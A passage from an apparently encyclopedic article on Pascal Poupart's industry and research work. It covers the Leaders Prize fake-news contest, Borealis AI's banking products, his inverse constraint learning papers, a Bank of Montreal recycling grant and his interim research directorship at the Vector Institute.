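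Communitech, a technology hub in the Waterloo region, ran the contest with the venture capital firm Leaders Fund and the Schulich Foundation, which provided the $1 million prize. The University of Waterloo was the academic partner. According to Communitech's *Leaders Prize at True North puts up $1M to fight fake news* (2019), the contest was created because human fact-checkers were too slow and expensive to keep up with false reports online. The organizers revealed the task in June 2019. Borealis AI described the same task when it announced Poupart's role at the Waterloo opening event, so the event probably took place that month or later.

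In the first phase, programs had to label claims as true, partly true or false. *LiT.RL Team Enters a Canada-wide 1 Million Dollar Competition* (Rubin, 2019) gave an example of a true claim, that Justin Trudeau had been Canada's prime minister since 2015. Rubin's team at Western University had previously built tools that looked for general signs of deception in news, and checking individual claims was harder. Entries were due on 18 November 2019.

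The organizers supplied 15,555 labelled claims and 64,974 related articles, about four for each claim. According to *Fact or Fake News* (Guo, 2024), 48% of the claims were false, 41% partly true and 11% true. Guo and two other students used the data for a course project, too late to enter the contest. They measured their models with a weighted F1 score, which rises as a model finds more of the claims that belong under each label and puts fewer other claims there.

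A program that called everything false scored 31%. The students' two best models scored 60%, but one found just 2% of the true claims and the other found none. Their simpler neural network found 17% of them but scored only 40% overall. The finalists may well have done much better, but these results show how a program could get a respectable score while being useless for recognizing true news. Guo suspected that a claim's source was a better clue than its wording. A program that relied on this clue would judge speakers by their records without checking any facts.

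The second phase was harder because programs also had to give evidence and a written explanation for each label. According to Communitech's *Top 10 Teams Vying for Leaders Prize Announced*, the winning program had to be the most "effective and efficient" and score more than 75% of a human baseline. If people scored 80 out of 100, a program would need more than 60. BetaKit's *Leaders Prize offers $1 million for an AI solution to fake news* (2019) reported that the scoring formula would follow in July 2019, but Communitech's announcements include neither the formula nor the human score.

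More than 150 teams applied, and ten reached the second phase in January 2020. Jay Mody, a software engineering student at McMaster University, was leading at that point, according to *Software Engineering student top finalist in $1M competition to combat fake news* (Hyunh, 2020). The organizers had planned to give the award in June, but the pandemic forced them to postpone it. One team dropped out, and the other nine had until 17 July to submit their final programs.

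The pandemic also made the task harder. Nima Shahbazi, a finalist, said in Communitech's *$1 million Leaders Prize winner to be named Sept. 10* that the truth about COVID-19 changed every day, so a program had to account for when someone made a claim and what health authorities were saying at the time. Poupart's colleagues had studied a similar problem in their work on facts with dates, though there is no sign that any team used their methods.

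Bill (Yu) Wu of the team Ava won the prize in September. Communitech's *‘Fake News’ Meets Real Adversary as $1M Leaders Prize Awarded* reports that a panel of Canadian industry experts judged the entries and that Wu's had the top scores for accuracy. It does not give the scores, so readers cannot tell from it how close the winning program came to human fact-checkers.

It is also unclear how much Poupart shaped the contest. Communitech's announcements quote the organizers, the university's president and several contestants, but not him. He seems not to have commented publicly on misinformation in connection with the prize.

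### The institute and its Waterloo office after 2020

The institute moved further into banking products after Poupart left. In late 2021 RBC launched NOMI Forecast, which uses recurring payments to predict a customer's cash flow over the next seven days. RBC's *Banking on the future* calls it the first product to bring Borealis AI's technology into the bank's retail business. In November 2022 RBC Capital Markets (2022) added a second trading algorithm, Aiden Arrival. Its benchmark is the share price when the client's order arrives, before the client's own trades have affected it. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* that the bank also planned to use the technology for currencies and interest-rate products.

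In 2026 RBC Borealis lists four applications on its website: Aiden, NOMI, Lumina and ATOM. It now defines its research as AI for financial services, but its recent papers range more widely, including 2026 papers on whether language models can use what they know to predict events and on how to compress models so that they need less memory. It still lists AdverTorch and the private data toolbox among its open-source tools.

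Two of the institute's three long-term research problems are close to topics Poupart worked on there. "Asynchronous Temporal Models" deal with events at irregular times, as Time2Vec did, and ATOM probably takes its name from them. "Non-Cooperative Learning in Competing Markets" concerns agents with conflicting interests. The institute continued that line of work without him in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal, 2021). These similarities do not show that the current products use his methods.

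The Waterloo office stayed open after Poupart's time as director. *Beyond the buzz*, an undated R+T Park profile, describes Khaled Ammar hiring data architects, researchers and University of Waterloo students there. Ammar had joined the institute in 2020 to lead its data team and was finishing a doctorate at the university on systems for processing large dynamic graphs, the subject of the laboratory's survey. By then the institute was putting more effort into engineering for the bank's business needs. It is unclear whether the office is still open in 2026.

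## Research with company partners since 2020

Poupart's post at Borealis AI ended in 2020, and he stayed on as a professor at Waterloo. Neither he nor RBC appears to have given a reason publicly. He lists no company research post since then, but he lists a seat from 2022 on the advisory board of the AI Institute for Advances in Optimization, an American academic institute.

Poupart has kept working with companies, but from the university. Huawei's Canadian arm has supplied co-authors and resources for his research on inferring limits from behaviour, and the Bank of Montreal, one of RBC's competitors, is paying for part of a project on recycling. The Vector Institute's profile of him also lists Microsoft, Manulife and others as collaborators but gives no dates, so it is hard to tell which of these partnerships came after his time at RBC.

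### Inferring an expert's limits

A reinforcement learning program rewarded for reaching its destination quickly will drive dangerously unless someone sets limits on it. Good drivers respect more limits than anyone could write down, but recording them is fairly easy. Researchers use inverse constraint learning to try to infer the limits from such recordings. Of all Poupart's research, this work belongs most clearly to trustworthy machine learning, and RBC's RESPECT AI site had offered no code for the problem it addresses.

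Suppose a driver always takes a route worth 7 points when another is worth 10. If the points cover everything the driver wants, some hidden limit must rule out the better route, perhaps because it passes a school. The method describes the limit by giving each route a cost and setting a threshold, β, that the expected cost may not exceed. If β = 1, a cost of 1 for the driver's route and 2 for the other would explain the choice.

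The reward r is generally known and the cost c is not. Researchers look for a c that makes a program behave like the expert when it maximizes its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below β. They can fix β in advance because doubling both β and every cost doesn't change which behavior is allowed.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for learning "soft" limits, which only have to hold on average. In the paper's example, a hard limit of 3 units of energy forbids every trip that uses more, while a soft one allows a trip that uses 5 if other trips bring the average down to 3. Most earlier methods learned hard limits, which work poorly when outcomes depend partly on chance, because the risk of a breach can rarely be reduced to zero.

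Soft limits make the driver's choice more informative. If the driver's route cost 0.5, a program could take the other route on one trip in three and still have an average cost of exactly 1, while earning 8 points a trip instead of 7. A cost of 0.5 therefore can't explain why a driver never takes the higher-scoring route.

The method alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible within the current limit, using proximal policy optimization, which RBC also used for Aiden. The second raises the cost of what the method's own policies have done so far, while trying to keep the expert's cost at or below β. In the example, the program would begin with no effective limit and choose the route worth 10. The second step would push that route's cost above the limit, and the program would move towards the driver's route.

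Gaurav and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this procedure ends with the expert's behaviour, provided that only one policy earns the expert's reward. The idealized version raises the lowest cost among the earlier policies, which is difficult to compute. The version they ran instead raises a weighted average of the costs of all the earlier policies, and the proof does not cover it.

### Tests on grids and highways

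In one experiment, the program had to recover a hidden constraint in a seven-by-seven grid. Gaurav and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the learned cost function and the true one. Their method scored 0.04, against 0.21 for an earlier method of learning constraints and 0.25 for one adapted from imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert. If the true cost is always 0 or 1, guessing 0.5 everywhere would also score 0.25. The new method also had the lowest error in three other simulated tasks, one on a second grid and two that involved balancing a pole on a cart.

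The new method's advantage in reproducing the expert's behaviour was less consistent. On the second grid it came much closer to the expert than either rival, with a dissimilarity score of 0.36 against 1.73 and 1.76. On the first grid it scored 1.26 and the imitation method 1.29, effectively a tie given how much the new method's score varied between its five runs. The researchers acknowledged that the earlier constraint method might have needed more careful tuning, so the comparison may underrate that method.

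They also used recordings of real traffic, including drone footage of German highways. Nobody knows the true limit there, so they checked whether each learned cost function penalized combinations of speed and distance that real drivers had used. Theirs penalized them less than the other two did. This is weak evidence on its own, because a cost function that penalized nothing would get a perfect result.

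The method's main weakness is that it assumes the expert has good judgement. If the driver takes the route worth 7 out of habit, the program will infer a limit that does not exist. Gaurav and colleagues expected this with imperfect experts. They also assumed that the reward was known and that there was only one limit to find, because many combinations of rewards and limits can produce the same behaviour.

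The University of Waterloo lists Gaurav as one of Poupart's doctoral students. Kasra Rezaee worked for Huawei Technologies Canada, and the third author, Guiliang Liu, was at a university in Shenzhen. Huawei Canada, the Ontario and federal governments, and the companies that sponsor the Vector Institute provided resources for the research at Waterloo.

### How much evidence is enough

Two Huawei employees, Rezaee and Mohammed Elmahgiubi, helped write a second paper, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Its first author was Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian, the former Borealis AI intern, who had moved to the Vector Institute. The method is meant to show users how far they can trust a learned limit. They can ask for a limit that is, with 90% confidence for example, at least as strict as the true one.

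They illustrate it with a driver changing lanes, where the unknown quantity is the fraction of people who would judge a manoeuvre safe. The program represents uncertainty about that fraction with a beta distribution, a standard way of describing an unknown proportion, and uses a cautious estimate from the low end of the distribution.

If four expert drives count fully in favour of a manoeuvre and none against, the program calculates with 90% confidence that at least 63% of people would call it safe. With 19 such drives, the 63% rises to 89%. In practice, a neural network compares the manoeuvre with each expert drive and sets how much that drive counts for or against it, so the stated confidence is only as reliable as those comparisons.

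With few recordings, the learned limit is very strict, and a program that obeys it may earn little reward, so the user also sets a minimum reward. If the program can't reach it, the method reports that there are too few recordings, and the user can collect more and try again. This is probably the most practical part of the work for a company, since recording expert drivers costs money.

### Whether learned limits carry over

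A simpler approach is to lower the reward for whatever the expert avoids instead of setting a separate limit. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found a trade-off between its simplicity and how well the result generalizes. In the driving example, deducting 4 points from the route past the school leaves it worth 6, so the program takes the other route, which is worth 7. But if the route past the school is later worth 15, the same deduction leaves 11 and the program takes it. An explicit limit would still rule it out. Poupart, Gaurav and Liu co-wrote the paper, which lists only universities and the Vector Institute as affiliations.

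Explicit limits don't always carry over to other machines either. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) showed that inverse constraint learning recovers the situations where failure has become inevitable, as well as those where it has already happened. The point at which failure becomes inevitable depends on the machine that produced the recordings.

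A truck that needs 40 metres to stop will crash if it is only 30 metres from a wall. A good truck driver never gets into that position, so the program learns to forbid it. A car that can stop in 20 metres would be safe there, and the truck's limit would restrict it unnecessarily. Using the car's limit on the truck is worse, because it could let the truck get too close to the wall. This matters for any company that hopes to collect recordings on one vehicle and use the result on another.

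Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is still a small field. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it emerging and covers several problems that the 2022 method left aside, such as inferring rewards and constraints together. Other researchers are applying the idea to robotics and control. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses it to train functions that keep a machine within a safe region. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) cites the confidence paper.

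### Recycling rare earths with the Bank of Montreal

Poupart's best-documented recent project with a company is a four-year study of recycling rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for batteries, semiconductors and electric vehicles. The University of Waterloo announced it in March 2026 in *Pascal Poupart and Luis Ricardez-Sandoval receive $480k grant from BMO and Mitacs* (2026). Ricardez-Sandoval is a chemical engineer at Waterloo. The Bank of Montreal is contributing $216,000 and Mitacs $264,000, and the project will train four doctoral students and one master's student.

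Companies rarely recycle these elements, partly because most discarded products contain so little of them. The researchers want a program that takes a given waste stream and a list of elements to recover, then designs a recycling process that is technically workable, sustainable and profitable. They plan to use constrained reinforcement learning, in which the program knows the limits from the start. Gaurav and colleagues tried to solve the reverse of this problem. The researchers will also use methods for acting on incomplete information, Poupart's speciality since his doctorate, because nobody can measure everything that happens in a chemical process. They also want to transfer what the program learns about one process to others.

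The bank will contribute "technical and managerial insights", join internal discussions and take part in public presentations. It will also comment on the researchers' methods and on how the public might see the results. In return, the university says, the bank will be able to use the findings in its strategic decisions. The announcement does not mention a plan for the bank to use the software.

Mitacs is a Canadian non-profit organization that uses mostly public money to share the cost of research with outside partners. Students and postdoctoral researchers do the work under a professor's supervision. In this project Mitacs is paying 55% and the bank 45%. The total is $120,000 a year, or $24,000 a year for each student if all five stayed for the full four years. That is useful support for a research group, but it would not fund a laboratory like the one Poupart ran at Borealis AI.

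The project brings together an AI researcher, a domain expert and a company, as Leyton-Brown and colleagues recommended. It lasts four years instead of the one year they criticized.

### A bank's laboratory and a bank's grant

Borealis AI's researchers worked for RBC, and Poupart divided his time between the lab and the university. On the recycling project, both professors work for Waterloo and the grant supports students. This largely answers the objection that companies draw professors away from teaching. But the Bank of Montreal gets less of Poupart's time than RBC did, and it will not have gained a research team of its own when the grant ends.

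It is less clear which arrangement gives researchers more freedom to choose their questions. Borealis AI promised its researchers that they could direct their own work, and Poupart's papers there ranged well beyond banking. But RBC owned the institute and could change its purpose, as the turn towards finance by 2020 shows. The recycling team has a narrower brief because it has committed to one problem. The bank advises on that problem but, as far as the announcement shows, does not direct the work.

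Both arrangements seem compatible with publishing. Borealis AI published heavily, although RBC also patented two of the methods. Huawei employees appear as authors on publicly available papers. The university has not published the terms of the recycling grant, so it is unclear whether the Bank of Montreal can delay papers or claim rights to inventions. The team has a strong reason to resist long delays because doctoral students need to write theses.

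### The Vector Institute

In January 2026, Poupart became interim research director of the Vector Institute, the Toronto AI institute where he has held a chair since 2018. The institute's *Annual report 2025-26* gives this date but also lists Daniel Roy as research director. Roy held the post in 2025, when the institute quoted him as research director. The report probably lists both men because each served during the year it covers, as it also lists a vice-president whom it elsewhere calls "former". The university's March announcement omitted the word "interim", but Poupart's profile at the institute still includes it, and there is no sign of a permanent appointment.

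Graham Taylor was the Vector Institute's interim research director from August 2021 until the institute confirmed him in the post in September 2022. In the institute's *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director* (2022), he described the job as representing its researchers, then more than 700, on the senior leadership team. The institute now counts 1,488 people in its research community.

In this post, Poupart helps lead the institute's research and is again in regular contact with industry, this time with many companies at once. More than 30 sponsors help fund the institute alongside the federal and Ontario governments, and it reported 17 joint projects with sponsors in 2025–26. The founding sponsors include RBC, his former employer, and the Bank of Montreal, his current research partner.

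He does not seem to have said anything publicly about industry or AI safety as interim director. The annual report has messages from the institute's chair and its president but none from him, and he is not among the nine researchers its safety section lists as having joined a national AI safety research programme. However, the University of Waterloo lists the safety of systems that coordinate several language models among his current projects, along with inverse constraint learning.
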